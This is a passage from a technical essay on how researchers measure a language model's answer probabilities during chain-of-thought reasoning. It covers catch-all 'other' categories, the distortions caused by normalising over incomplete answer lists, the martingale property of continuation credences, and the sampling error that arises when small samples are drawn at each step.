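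Models rarely have trouble making the probabilities sum to one. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) asked for category probabilities on 3,581 sentences and rejected any response whose total was off by more than a millionth. Only two responses from Sonnet 5 and four from Qwen3-32B failed any of the validity checks, which included this one. But a model can get the total right just by following the instruction, so a correct total doesn't guarantee that it would give the same answer the same probability in a different list.

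Asking about each answer separately removes the instruction to make the probabilities add up to one, so the total can be higher or lower. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) asks a model how confident it is in a claim and in each of several alternatives it generated. The confidences tend to add up to more than one, especially when the model is uncertain. If three competing answers get 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the total is 1.6, and subtracting it from one gives −0.6 for the unlisted answers. When the total exceeds one, the method divides each confidence by it, which leaves nothing for unlisted answers. Otherwise it keeps the original numbers.

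A stated probability is also awkward to collect partway through a chain of thought. The prompt in *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) tells the model to reason step by step and then give a few possible answers to a mathematics problem, always including "None of the above". If a researcher inserted this prompt at sentence 13, the model would reason further before giving its probabilities, so they would describe a later point that the original trace might never have reached.

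### Fault trees and support theory

People also give too little probability to a category labelled "other". Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate what share of failures each would explain. The full diagram had six named causes and a branch for "all other problems", which received 7.8%. A shorter diagram left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

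People who saw the full diagram gave those three causes and "all other problems" a combined 46.8%. People who saw the shorter diagram should therefore have given about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they gave it 14.0%. Most of the missing probability went to the causes still shown in the diagram. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. People judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves, and each description has a certain strength of evidence, its support s. The judged probability of A rather than B is

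s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Splitting a category into named parts can raise the total probability people give it, because the names bring to mind possibilities that the general description did not. In one study, people estimated a 58% probability that a death was due to natural causes. When others judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, the three average estimates added up to 73%.

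Random error can produce a similar pattern. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) considers theories of this kind because the models it tested made errors like those of people. In one theory, a person judges a probability by recalling examples and misreads a fraction d of them, so the average estimate of a true probability p is (1 − 2d)p + d. This pulls estimates towards one half and inflates small probabilities the most. With d = 0.05, an "other" category with a true probability of 0.25 gets an average estimate of 0.275. If the category consists of 25 answers with a probability of 0.01 each, judging them separately gives an average of 0.059 for each answer and a total of 1.475.

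### The same effect in language models

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested two of support theory's predictions on the decision model Jev and on Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. Each of the 160 test items had exactly three possible labels. When asked about one label at a time, Jev gave the three labels probabilities that added up to 1.14 on average, and support theory predicts a total above 1. Qwen did not show this excess. The paper also compared two descriptions of the same pair of labels, "not X" and "either Y or Z". Support theory predicts a higher probability for the second description because it names both labels, but neither model showed this.

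The questions about "not X" are a simple test of an "other" category, since the probabilities of "X" and "not X" should sum to one. Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the experimenters read its token probabilities and by 0.122 when it stated its probabilities in words. In 196 of 480 pairs, Qwen's token probabilities made "no" the more likely answer for both statements.

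Merging two options can even lead a model to give the pair a lower probability than it gave one of them alone. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) asked decision models questions about images. For one image, a model with 0.85 billion parameters gave the correct option, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When they replaced "upper left" and "bottom right" with a single option that joined them by "or", the model gave that option only 0.31.

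Over 3,427 merged options, the average shortfall was 11.5 percentage points, and a model with 26 billion parameters still fell short by 5.4 points. Noh and colleagues compare this with the human pattern, but the resemblance is only partial. The merged option still names both answers, and in the original version of support theory, a description that names both should keep their full support. Forgotten possibilities therefore cannot fully explain the shortfall in these models.

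Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, compared the probabilities of broad categories with the summed probabilities of their specific labels on 2,500 texts. Making the two agree would require moving 22% to 35% of Jev's probability, depending on the set of texts, and 42% to 69% for Laya, another decision model. These figures measure how much the two disagree, but not whether splitting a category raised its probability.

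All of these tests use categories with known contents. No one seems to have published a version of the fault-tree experiment in which a language model divides its probability between named answers and an open-ended "other", and the experimenters then move answers in and out of "other".

### The catch-all hypothesis

Philosophers of science face the same problem when they assign probabilities to theories. A scientist can list the known explanations of some evidence, but the true one may not be on the list. Shimony (1970), in *Scientific Inference*, added a "catch-all hypothesis", which states that none of the listed theories is true.

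Updating the probability of a hypothesis requires its likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Nobody can calculate this for the catch-all, "something I have not thought of". Suppose theories A and B start with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for the catch-all. The evidence has a likelihood of 0.4 under A and 0.1 under B. If its likelihood under the catch-all is 0, A's new probability is 0.87. If it is 1, A's new probability is 0.47. The odds of A against B are 6.7 to 1 in both cases, so one response is to compare only the named theories and make no claim about their absolute probabilities.

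*Bayes or Bust?* (Earman, 1992) discusses "shaving off", which takes a new theory's probability from the catch-all and leaves the probabilities of the existing theories unchanged. This works only if the catch-all was large enough. Suppose A has 0.60, B has 0.35 and the catch-all has 0.05, and the new theory X turns out to be as credible as A. Shaving off can give X at most 0.05. Another rule keeps the ratio of A to B but lets both shrink. If the catch-all stays at 0.05, A and X get 0.37 each and B gets 0.21.

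Some AI systems add hypotheses as they go. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes a system that asks a user questions and keeps probabilities for several unknown factors, such as whether a patient's headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. If its remaining questions look unlikely to settle the matter, it asks a language model to propose a new factor and multiplies the old probabilities by those of the new factor's values. If "chronic" has probability 0.6 and the new factor's three values have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, "chronic" splits into three cases with probabilities 0.30, 0.18 and 0.12, which still add up to 0.6.

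In tests on medical cases, switching this expansion off lowered accuracy from 67.9% to 58.6%. When BALAR prompts the language model for the new factor's probabilities, it includes the conversation so far to take earlier evidence into account. But BALAR has no catch-all. It can divide its existing possibilities more finely, but no probability would be left for a fourth headache pattern, because the other three already sum to one.

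### What a parser's leftover category contains

A parser's leftover category can contain at least four kinds of output:

- real answers that are not on the list;
- reasoning that reached the token limit before giving an answer;
- refusals and replies such as "I don't know";
- malformed output, such as an answer outside the required box or two answers at once.

Researchers would normally count only the real answers as part of the unlisted mass. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) counts wrong answers, refusals and unreadable outputs separately for a prompting method that lets models decline to answer, but counts unreadable outputs as wrong answers for the methods that force a choice. This affected only 51 of 8,987 outputs for each forced-choice method, but the questions were multiple-choice. Continuations from the middle of a long chain of thought can run out of tokens much more often,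 and Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues put those without a readable answer in a null category.

Unfinished reasoning is especially troublesome because it tends to become rarer as the trace goes on. A continuation from an early sentence has more left to write and is more likely to reach the token limit. The invented counts below are for 100 continuations from each of two steps:

| Output | Step 10 | Step 60 |
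|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 48 |
| B | 15 | 24 |
| C | 5 | 8 |
| Real answers outside the list | 10 | 16 |
| Unfinished reasoning | 30 | 3 |
| Malformed output | 8 | 1 |
| Refusals | 2 | 0 |
| Whole leftover category | 50 | 20 |

The measured credence in A rises from 0.30 to 0.48 and the leftover category falls from 0.50 to 0.20 only because more outputs finished in time and in the right format. Among the readable answers, A has exactly half at both steps and the unlisted answers have a sixth, so the rise is not evidence that the model has settled on A.

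Dropping the unreadable outputs is correct only if they would have led to the same mix of answers as the readable ones. That is doubtful, since the longest continuations may be the ones where a problem with A came up. Without this assumption, real unlisted answers could account for 10 to 48 of the outputs at step 10 and 16 to 20 at step 60, so these counts don't show whether the unlisted mass rose or fell.

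A higher token limit narrows these ranges. Forcing an answer when a continuation reaches the limit produces a readable answer, but it mixes forced answers into the continuation distribution. If the parser makes each of the 38 unfinished or malformed outputs at step 10 its own class, the extra singletons raise the Good-Turing estimate by 0.38.

### Testing an "other" option by splitting it

A researcher can test whether an "other" category is consistent by naming one of the answers hidden in it. Write q for the probabilities before the change and q′ for those after it. If x is the newly named answer, two things should hold:

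q′(a) = q(a) for every answer a already on the list

q′(x) + q′(other) = q(other)

Suppose a model in the bits problem gives 0.70 to "20" and 0.30 to "other". When "19" is added to the list, the model gives 0.50 to "20", 0.35 to "19" and 0.15 to "other". Listing "19" separately has moved 0.20 from "20" to the other answers, raising their total from 0.30 to 0.50.

A parser's leftover category passes the test trivially, as long as adding an answer to the list doesn't change how the parser assigns the other outputs. In the running example, with 16 continuations and A, B and C on the list, the leftover category contains D, E and F. Adding D to the list moves one output, so the category falls from 3/16 to 2/16 and nothing else changes. The category would pass even if it consisted mostly of unfinished reasoning.

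The model has to answer again to choose "none of the above" or state a probability, so the test can fail. A failure has at least two possible explanations. The model may have underrated "other" because nothing in the word suggests 19, as in the fault-tree experiment. Or naming 19 may have led the model to check it and find that it works, which is a good reason to lower its credence in 20. The researcher can separate these explanations by also naming a clearly wrong answer. If "20" loses as much probability to the wrong answer as it does to "19", the list is the likely cause.

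A splitting test can't detect effects smaller than the model's ordinary instability, so it needs to measure that instability both by changing the options in ways that shouldn't matter and by repeating questions. When Noh and colleagues added an irrelevant option from another question, the probabilities of the original options, rescaled to sum to one, shifted by 5.5 percentage points on the smallest model. Reordering the options had an effect of the same size. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice and found that its inconsistencies were about five times as large as the differences between repeats.

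Noh and colleagues reduced the smallest model's average inconsistency on merged options from 14.8 to 5.8 points by training it on questions with regrouped options. Training it on the correct answers alone raised the inconsistency to 19.3 points.

To measure a credence trajectory, the researcher needs to run the test at several steps. Suppose naming "19" adds 0.20 to the split category early in the reasoning but only 0.02 after the model has calculated the answer. Part of any change in the probability of "other" between those steps then comes from the wording of the list.

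## What normalising over a list does to a credence trajectory

Many measurements have no "other" option and report only normalised credences. With M_k now standing for the unlisted mass at step k,

normalised credence in a = p_k(a) / (1 − M_k)

*JET* (2026), which scores candidate answers by their probability under the model, gives the example of two candidates with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02. Normalising turns these into 0.75 and 0.25, and would give the same values for 0.72 and 0.24. *JET* also warns that adding or duplicating a candidate changes the result. If the more probable candidate appears on the list twice, the three entries get 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14.

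M_k can differ from step to step in a trajectory, so a normalised credence can change because the unnormalised credence changed, the unlisted mass changed, or both.

### When only the unlisted mass changes

Suppose the list contains A and B, and the model's credence in A is the same at two steps:

| | Earlier step | Later step |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Credence in B | 0.20 | 0.60 |
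| Unlisted mass | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Normalised credence in A | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Normalised credence in B | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The model has moved 0.40 of its probability from unlisted answers to B, and the probability of A has not changed. A plot of normalised credences would show A falling from 0.60 to 0.33, as if A had lost nearly half of its probability to B.

Normalising can also hide a change in the credences. Suppose the credences in A and B fall from 0.30 and 0.20 to 0.03 and 0.02, so that the model now gives nearly all its probability to answers off the list. The normalised credences stay at 0.60 and 0.40, and the plot is flat.

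The change from one step to the next has two factors:

new normalised credence / old normalised credence = (p_{k+1}(a) / p_k(a)) × ((1 − M_k) / (1 − M_{k+1}))

In the table, A's own factor is 1 and the other factor is 0.50/0.90, or 0.56, so A's normalised credence falls from 0.60 to 0.33. If the researcher reports the listed total, 1 − M_k, at each step, as Dixon does, readers can multiply the normalised credence by that total to recover the true credence.

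At each step, the normalised credence exceeds the true one by M_k times the normalised credence. If half the probability is unlisted (M_k = 0.5), a normalised credence of 0.60 is therefore 0.30 too high. If the researcher can show that M_k never exceeds 0.10, then when the normalised credence rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the true credence must also have risen, because it was at most 0.60 before and at least 0.63 after. Without such a limit, the true credence could have risen or fallen.

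### What normalising preserves

At each step, normalising divides the credences of A and B by the same number, so it preserves their ratio. With either true or normalised credences, A was 1.5 times as probable as B at the earlier step and half as probable at the later one. The log-odds of A against B, which are the logarithm of this ratio, go from 0.41 to −0.69 in both cases. Normalising also preserves the order of the listed answers.

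Normalising changes an answer's odds against all other answers. A's true odds are 3 to 7 at both steps, but its normalised odds are 3 to 2 at the first step and 1 to 2 at the second. Normalising also changes the entropy, the gap between the top two answers, and the step at which an answer crosses a threshold such as 0.5.

A ratio also can't show which of the two answers moved. It fell from 1.5 to 0.5 here because B gained probability, but it would have fallen by the same amount if A had dropped to 0.10 and B had stayed at 0.20. The ratio is therefore enough to support the claim "the model came to prefer B to A", but supporting "the model lost confidence in A" also requires knowing the unlisted mass.

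### Lists chosen with hindsight

For open-ended questions, it is convenient to collect the list from the end of the reasoning, where the answers are few and clearly stated. But that list covers most of the probability at the end and possibly very little at the beginning, when the model may have given probability to answers it later dropped.

Suppose the final answers are mostly A and occasionally B, so the researcher lists those two and goes back over the trace:

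| Point in the trace | A | B | Unlisted | Normalised credence in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One third | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Two thirds | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| End | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The credence in A rises ninefold, from 0.10 to 0.90, but the normalised credence less than doubles, from 0.50 to 0.95. If the researcher dates the model's commitment to the first point where the normalised credence in A passes 0.70, the commitment will appear to come a third of the way through the reasoning, when the true credence is only 0.30. The true credence doesn't pass 0.70 until after the two-thirds point. Much of the reasoning would then look like an explanation written after the decision, even though it led the model to A.

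In the extreme case, every final answer in the sample is A. The list then has one entry, and its normalised credence is 1 at every step, including before the model has written anything.

Lists from the start of the trace cause the opposite error. Suppose the early samples contained only B and C, and the model ends with credences of 0.95 in A, 0.03 in B and 0.02 in C. Normalising over the list gives final credences of 0.60 for B and 0.40 for C, so the model looks undecided between two answers that both have very low credence.

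CoVo, an earlier method that *STEP* adapts, builds a list of this kind by sampling several complete reasoning traces for a question and taking their distinct final answers as candidates. At each step of a trace, it checks whether the trace's own final answer has a higher average log-probability per token than the other candidates. The trace's consistency score is the share of steps where it does.

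CoVo compares the candidates without dividing by their total, so changes in the probability of unlisted answers do not distort the comparison. But its candidates are only the answers that the sampled traces ended with. If another answer was ahead early on, it can't count against the final answer, so leaving it out can raise the consistency score but never lower it.

### Why continuation credences keep the same average

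A continuation credence already averages over everything the model might write next, so its expected change from one sentence to the next is zero. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

The total for a fixed list of answers has the same property, and therefore so does the unlisted mass M_k. If half the probability is off the list now, the unlisted mass after the next sentence may be larger or smaller, but it averages one half.

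*BRIAR* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to train reasoning models, with the probability of a correct final answer as the credence. It also shows that the property limits how much a credence can move in total. If a credence starts at p, its squared changes over the whole trace add up to p × (1 − p) on average. For an answer that starts at 0.30, the total is 0.21. Each change of 0.20 or more adds at least 0.04 to that total, so a trace of any length can contain only about five such changes on average.

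Normalised credences have no such limit. If the true credences in A and B start at 0.010 each, and A rises to 0.018 while B falls to 0.002, the normalised credence in A jumps from 0.50 to 0.90, although the true credence in A has risen by only 0.008.

The constant average depends on several conditions:

- **One sampling policy throughout.** The model and settings that write the trace must also write the continuations. A temperature of 0.6 for the trace and 1.0 for the continuations would break the rule.
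- **A list fixed in advance.** Answers chosen because they turned up at the end have credences that tend to rise.
- **The same treatment of unfinished reasoning.** If every continuation gets a fresh token limit, those from later steps finish more often, and the share without an answer falls predictably.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, break the single-policy condition by giving a weak model part of a stronger model's reasoning and letting it finish. With as little as 20% of that reasoning, the weak model could solve problems it had previously failed. Its credence in the correct answer therefore rises predictably, because it would rarely have written that text itself.

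When all the conditions hold, the average credence in A over many traces for the same question should be the same at step 10 as at step 40, apart from sampling error. A researcher can use this as a check, since a clear difference points to a change in the settings, the list or the way the program reads answers.

The same property has a different use for beliefs the model states in words. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests whether a model's initial stated belief predicts how that belief will change. It treats predictable changes as a sign of entrenchment, in which reasoning reinforces the model's prior view instead of responding to evidence. The tests include forecasting questions and questions about whether a conference accepted a paper. A true continuation credence satisfies the property however badly the model reasons, but bad reasoning can make a stated belief violate it.

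### Why normalised credences drift

Dividing by the listed total breaks the property. Suppose A has a credence of 0.30, B has 0.20 and the unlisted answers share 0.50. Two next sentences are equally likely:

| | Now | After one sentence | After the other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Credence in B | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Unlisted mass | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
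| Normalised credence in A | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The average credences and the average unlisted mass stay the same, but the average normalised credence in A rises from 0.60 to 0.78. The normalised credence also moves in the wrong direction both times. It falls when the true credence in A rises to 0.50, and it rises to 1.00 when the true credence drops to 0.10, because A is then the only listed answer left.

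A researcher who averaged normalised trajectories over many traces could take this rise as evidence that reasoning favours A. The drift arises because the average counts both cases equally, although the list has 90% of the probability in one and 10% in the other. Weighting each normalised credence by its listed total removes it:

(0.90 × 0.56 + 0.10 × 1.00) / (0.90 + 0.10) = 0.60

The average normalised credence in an answer drifts upwards if the normalised credence is negatively correlated with the listed total, and downwards if they are positively correlated. It stays constant if they are uncorrelated, for instance when the listed total never changes.

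Normalising can also fail when a trace ends on an unlisted answer, because the probabilities of A and B can both reach zero, which makes the normalised credence zero divided by zero. Leaving those traces out of the average restricts it to traces that ended on a listed answer, which is another form of hindsight.

### Selecting traces and steps with hindsight

Even true credences drift if the researcher selects traces by their final answers. Bachmann and colleagues estimate the credence in the correct answer from 128 continuations at each point of a trace. They prove that, among traces that end with the correct answer, the average credence in that answer never falls from one step to the next.

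This follows from selection alone. In the example above, suppose A is the correct answer. A trace whose credence in A has risen to 0.50 is five times as likely to end in A as one whose credence has fallen to 0.10. Among traces that end in A, the two possible next sentences therefore occur in a ratio of 5 to 1, and the average credence after them is 0.43 instead of 0.30. The same rise would occur for any model whose credence changes, though Bachmann and colleagues interpret it as a sign that reasoning accumulates evidence.

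The theoretical result concerns averages, so individual traces can still fall. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, only 15% to 45% of correct traces, depending on the model, met Bachmann and colleagues' criterion for a steady rise. This is compatible with the theoretical result, although they find it surprising and say the two conflict.

Studies that track a trace's final answer, whether or not it is correct, make a similar selection. Because of that choice, some rise in credence is expected towards the end, so a rise alone isn't evidence of gradual reasoning.

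Plotting credences against the percentage of the trace completed also uses hindsight, because nobody knows a trace's length until it ends. Suppose the credence in A is 0.50 at step 1 of every trace. At step 2, the model settles on A in half the traces and stops. In the other half, it settles on B and writes two more steps to check it. The halfway point is step 1 for the short traces, where the credence in A is 0.50, and step 2 for the long ones, where it is zero. The average at the halfway point is therefore 0.25, although the average at every step is 0.50 if finished traces keep their final value.

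### Why forced answers escape the constraint

The constant average depends on the next step being something the model could write from the current text. A forced answer comes from a different text, which ends with a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" so that the model writes an answer instead of its next sentence of reasoning. Probability theory therefore doesn't require the forced credence now to equal the average forced credence one sentence later. In the bits problem, for example, the forced credence in 20 starts at 0.97 and will usually fall once the model does the calculation.

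Forced answers can also become less reliable as the reasoning goes on. Boppana and colleagues tested smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, forced answers matched the eventual answer less often in the second half of the trace than in the first. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations did not show the same drop. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer may rely too heavily on whatever the model is working out at that moment.

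A drift in forced credences can therefore be a real finding, but the researcher can't use the constant average to check it. If the researcher also normalises over an incomplete list, a predictable change in the model's forced answers produces the same kind of curve as a change in the total probability of the unlisted answers.

### Why multiple-choice options cause little trouble

The best-known trajectory studies normalise at every step and mostly avoid these problems because their questions are multiple-choice. Boppana and colleagues rescale the probabilities of the letters A to D, provided they are among the 20 most likely next tokens. They chose the wording that most often made the models answer immediately with one of the four letters. This keeps the probability outside the list low, and if it is at most 0.02, normalising raises each credence by at most 0.02.

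Forced answers and a second model reading the text gained accuracy at different rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates differed by 0.505 on MMLU-Redux but only 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.334 and 0.185. Because the list of options is complete, changes in the probability of unlisted answers are not a plausible explanation for the contrast between the benchmarks.

*STEP* uses normalised credences in the option letters to predict whether an answer is correct. Its best score averages the credence in the model's eventual answer over every line of the reasoning, giving later lines more weight. On MMLU questions answered by Qwen2.5-7B, this score had an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the best method that used only which option had the highest credence, and 0.54 for the entropy of the model's output.

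Lewis-Lim and colleagues also normalised over the options, and tracked the credence that each of eight models gave its eventual answer. In the distilled models, this credence often rose sharply near the end of the reasoning, frequently on the last step. It stayed mostly flat in ordinary instruction-tuned models, except on hard questions.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the distilled version of Qwen-32B scored 19% on CommonsenseQA before reasoning and 86% after it. The test has five options per question, so guessing would score 20%. An instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 87% without reasoning, so the distilled model probably did not lack the knowledge. They conclude that distilled models start from greater uncertainty and depend on their reasoning.

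Another possibility is that a model trained to reason at length gives very little probability to any letter when it has to answer at once. If the five letters had a total probability of 0.01, normalising would still scale their probabilities to add up to one, and small differences between unlikely tokens would decide the initial answer. Some of the frequent answer changes in distilled models could then be changes from an arbitrary starting point. The letters' total probability would help distinguish the two explanations, but normalising removes it.

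### What fails with open answers

For an open question, no list of answers covers nearly all the probability at every step. This is a risk for early exit, which stops the reasoning once the model seems sure of its answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux when a classifier with one output per option reached 95% confidence, which kept 97% of the original performance and used 68% fewer tokens. On an open question, two listed answers with credences of 0.19 and 0.01 also give a normalised confidence of 95%, so the same rule would stop the model while 80% of the probability was on other answers.

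*STEP*'s advantage over methods that record only the leading option comes from using the size of the credences, so the unlisted mass would distort its scores too. Normalising does not affect the simpler methods, because they depend only on the order of the listed answers, but they can still miss an unlisted answer that is more probable than any listed one.

For open questions, *STEP* proposes building a new list at each step from the model's most probable predictions. This would keep up with changes in the model's answers, but credences from different steps would no longer have the same list behind them. Suppose the list always contains the top two answers:

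| | Earlier step | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in A | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Credence in B | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Credence in C | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Listed answers | B and C | A and B |
| Normalised credence in A | 0 | 0.52 |

A rise of 0.02 moves A onto the list, and its normalised credence jumps from 0 to 0.52.

Open answers also have several wordings and often span several tokens. *STEP* identifies each option by its first token, which works for letters but not for "1/2" and "1/3" if both start with the token "1". Even when the researcher scores whole strings, a change of wording can look like a change of belief. Suppose the model's credence in one half is 0.60 at each of two steps, but the probability of the string "1/2" rises from 0.20 to 0.55 because the model stops writing "0.5". If the only other listed answer stays at 0.20, the normalised credence in "1/2" rises from 0.50 to 0.73.

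### Missing candidates in a forecasting study

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) shows what can and cannot be concluded from an incomplete list of answers. The study tested a 32-billion-parameter model on open-ended forecasting questions, such as where a court hearing would take place. It compared the answers the model gave after reasoning freely with those it gave when an empty reasoning section made it answer at once.

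On the main test set, 67% of forced answers matched the most common answer after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually not among the candidate answers. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that these confident errors reflect "genuine ignorance".

To measure how spread out the model's answers are, the paper decodes the eight most probable answer strings and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. If the statement about missing answers uses the same lists, an "absent" answer is one outside the top eight, and the model may still give it some probability.

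A string outside a true top eight can't be more probable than any of the eight, so its probability is at most one ninth, or 0.11. The limit is much lower when the eighth candidate is very unlikely, as it will be when the model is confident. Sarfati and colleagues' conclusion is therefore most convincing for the confident errors it describes. When the eight candidates are about equally likely, a correct answer outside the list could be almost as probable as they are.

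The limit applies to a single string, but an answer such as "the FBI" can be written as several strings. Eight strings can therefore contain fewer than eight answers, which makes the correct answer more likely to be missing.

Rescaling the probabilities also limits the measured spread. The largest possible entropy for eight candidates is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08, and the study's values run from 0 to 2.1. Some questions therefore reach the maximum, and the measure cannot distinguish a model with eight plausible answers from one with hundreds.

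The measure was still useful for sorting questions. After reasoning, the model was right on about 56% of the third of questions with the least spread, 39% of the middle third and 13% of the third with the most. A rule based partly on this spread let the model skip reasoning on some questions, which saved 30% to 47% of tokens without a measurable loss of accuracy. Sorting needs only a rough order, so it can work even when the total probability of the unlisted answers is unknown.

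The same method also found plausible candidates that never appeared in 50 sampled responses. But the lists describe the model before it reasons. In this study, reasoning corrected only 4% of the wrong forced answers and kept the same wrong answer in 72% of cases. Sarfati and colleagues attribute many of the failures to missing evidence, since reasoning cannot supply a fact that neither the prompt nor the model contains. In arithmetic, however, continuations can reach an answer that the eight most probable guesses miss, such as the product of 47 and 86.

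## What small separate samples at each step do to a credence trajectory

Researchers can sample a new set of answers at each step, instead of using a fixed list, and take each answer's frequency as its credence. The list then changes from step to step, and any answer missing from a sample gets a credence of zero at that step.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues used this method on sixteen open-weight models with 1.5 to 34 billion parameters. The questions came from ARC (multiple-choice science), GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) and the algebra part of MATH. Each model wrote one reasoning trace per question. The researchers sampled 16 continuations from the point before any reasoning and from every 16th token after it, with a temperature of 0.7 and top-p of 0.9. A trace of 240 tokens has 16 of these points, so it needs 256 continuations.

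The study summarises each trace with four kinds of measure:

| Property | How the study measures it |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Effective number of answers, averaged over the checkpoints |
| Switching | How often the leading answer changes, and how often an earlier leader returns |
| Movement | Total variation between neighbouring checkpoints |
| Commitment | The point from which one answer keeps a credence of at least 0.8 until the end |

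*Total variation* is half the sum of the absolute changes in all the credences. It runs from 0 to 1 and equals the amount of probability that has moved between answers.

The most accurate quarter of model-task combinations had fewer live answers, switched and moved less, and committed earlier than the average for the same task. The quarter with the shortest reasoning, which averaged 56 tokens and 18.6% accuracy, did the opposite. Instruction tuning led models to have fewer live answers, switch and move less, and commit earlier, while a higher temperature increased live answers and movement. Traces with nearly the same entropy at every point could still differ in which answer led.

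Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compute all of these measures from the plain sample frequencies and describe no correction for unseen answers.

### Breadth

Sixteen samples contain at most 16 different answers, so their plug-in entropy cannot exceed ln 16, or 2.77. A model that starts with 100 equally likely answers has an entropy of 4.61, but the average estimate from 16 samples is only 2.67. If the model ends up certain of one answer, the estimated entropy falls on average from 2.67 to 0, and the effective number of answers appears to fall from 14.5 to 1 instead of from 100 to 1.

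Narrowing near the start barely shows in the measured entropy. When the 100 equally likely answers shrink to 30 equally likely ones, the true entropy falls by 1.20, but the measured entropy falls by only 0.21 on average.

*Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) gives a lower bound on this shortfall when there are fewer samples than possible answers. For equally likely answers, the bound is twice the square of the average unseen mass. With 100 answers and 16 samples, the bound is 2 × 0.85², or 1.45, while the actual average shortfall is 1.93. The shortfall usually shrinks as the unseen mass shrinks during the reasoning, so the measured entropy falls less than the true entropy. Corrections such as Chao-Shen can reduce the error at each step.

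The ceiling probably matters little for these four question sets. ARC offers only a few options, and the effective number of answers had a standard deviation of only 1.34 across all models, tasks and traces. But the estimated entropy is also too low when the true entropy is well below the ceiling. In the running example, with three common answers and 25 rare ones, the true entropy is 2.09 and the average estimate from 16 samples is 1.53.

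### Movement

Two samples from the same distribution almost always differ, and total variation counts the difference as movement. For two samples of 16 answers, it is the share of each sample left over after pairing identical answers between them. With 100 equally likely answers, only about 2.2 of the 16 can be paired on average, so the measured movement averages 0.86.

In each row below, the model's credences are the same at two neighbouring checkpoints, so the true movement is zero:

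| Credences at both checkpoints | Average unseen mass | True entropy | Average measured entropy | Average measured movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 equally likely answers | 0.85 | 4.61 | 2.67 | 0.86 |
| The running example | 0.23 | 2.09 | 1.53 | 0.38 |
| Four equally likely answers | 0.01 | 1.39 | 1.29 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| One certain answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

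The false movement fades as the model settles on an answer, so a trace can seem to change faster at the start than at the end even if the model's credences changed at a steady pace throughout. Real movement is also hard to see at the start. If the model replaced all 100 answers with 100 new ones, the measured movement would be 1.00, only slightly more than the 0.86 measured when nothing changes.

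Unseen answers cause only part of this false movement. Samples from four equally likely answers miss 1% of the probability on average, so the 0.24 in that row is almost entirely ordinary sampling error. In the running example, the 25 rare answers have a quarter of the probability but cause more than half of the false movement, 0.22 of the 0.38.

The same thing happens with real models. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew 1,000 samples at each position of a reasoning trace for each of two questions and split them into groups. For groups of up to 200, the differences between groups were within 2% of what sampling error alone predicts. With hundreds of samples, most of the fluctuation along the trace disappeared, leaving long stable stretches and a few sharp changes. The experiments used two 8-billion-parameter models and multiple-choice questions with five answer categories,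 one of them "other". According to the paper, an AI agent produced the research and the first draft under human direction.

Bigelow and colleagues found that the error fell with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the samples halves it. Extra samples can help less on open-ended questions. With 100 equally likely answers, going from 16 samples to 64 reduces the false movement only from 0.86 to 0.62.

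Correcting each checkpoint separately and then computing the movement as before does not solve the problem in general. *Minimax Estimation of the L₁ Distance* (2017) studies a distance equal to twice the total variation. It shows that any such method has a worst-case squared error at least proportional to the number of answers divided by the number of samples, even if one of the two distributions is known exactly. This error is no better, in order of magnitude, than that from using the plain frequencies.

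False movement adds up along a trace. Suppose a model considers four answers equally likely at the first eight of 16 checkpoints, then settles on one of them in a single step:

| Measure | True value | Typical value from 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Total movement | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Directness | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| Evenness | 0.07 | 0.4 |

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues define directness as the distance between the first and last distributions divided by the total movement, and interpret low values as backtracking. Their measure of evenness is 1 when every step moves the credences equally, and close to zero when all the movement happens in one step. Small separate samples at each step make a single clean decision look gradual and wandering.

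### Ties and false switches

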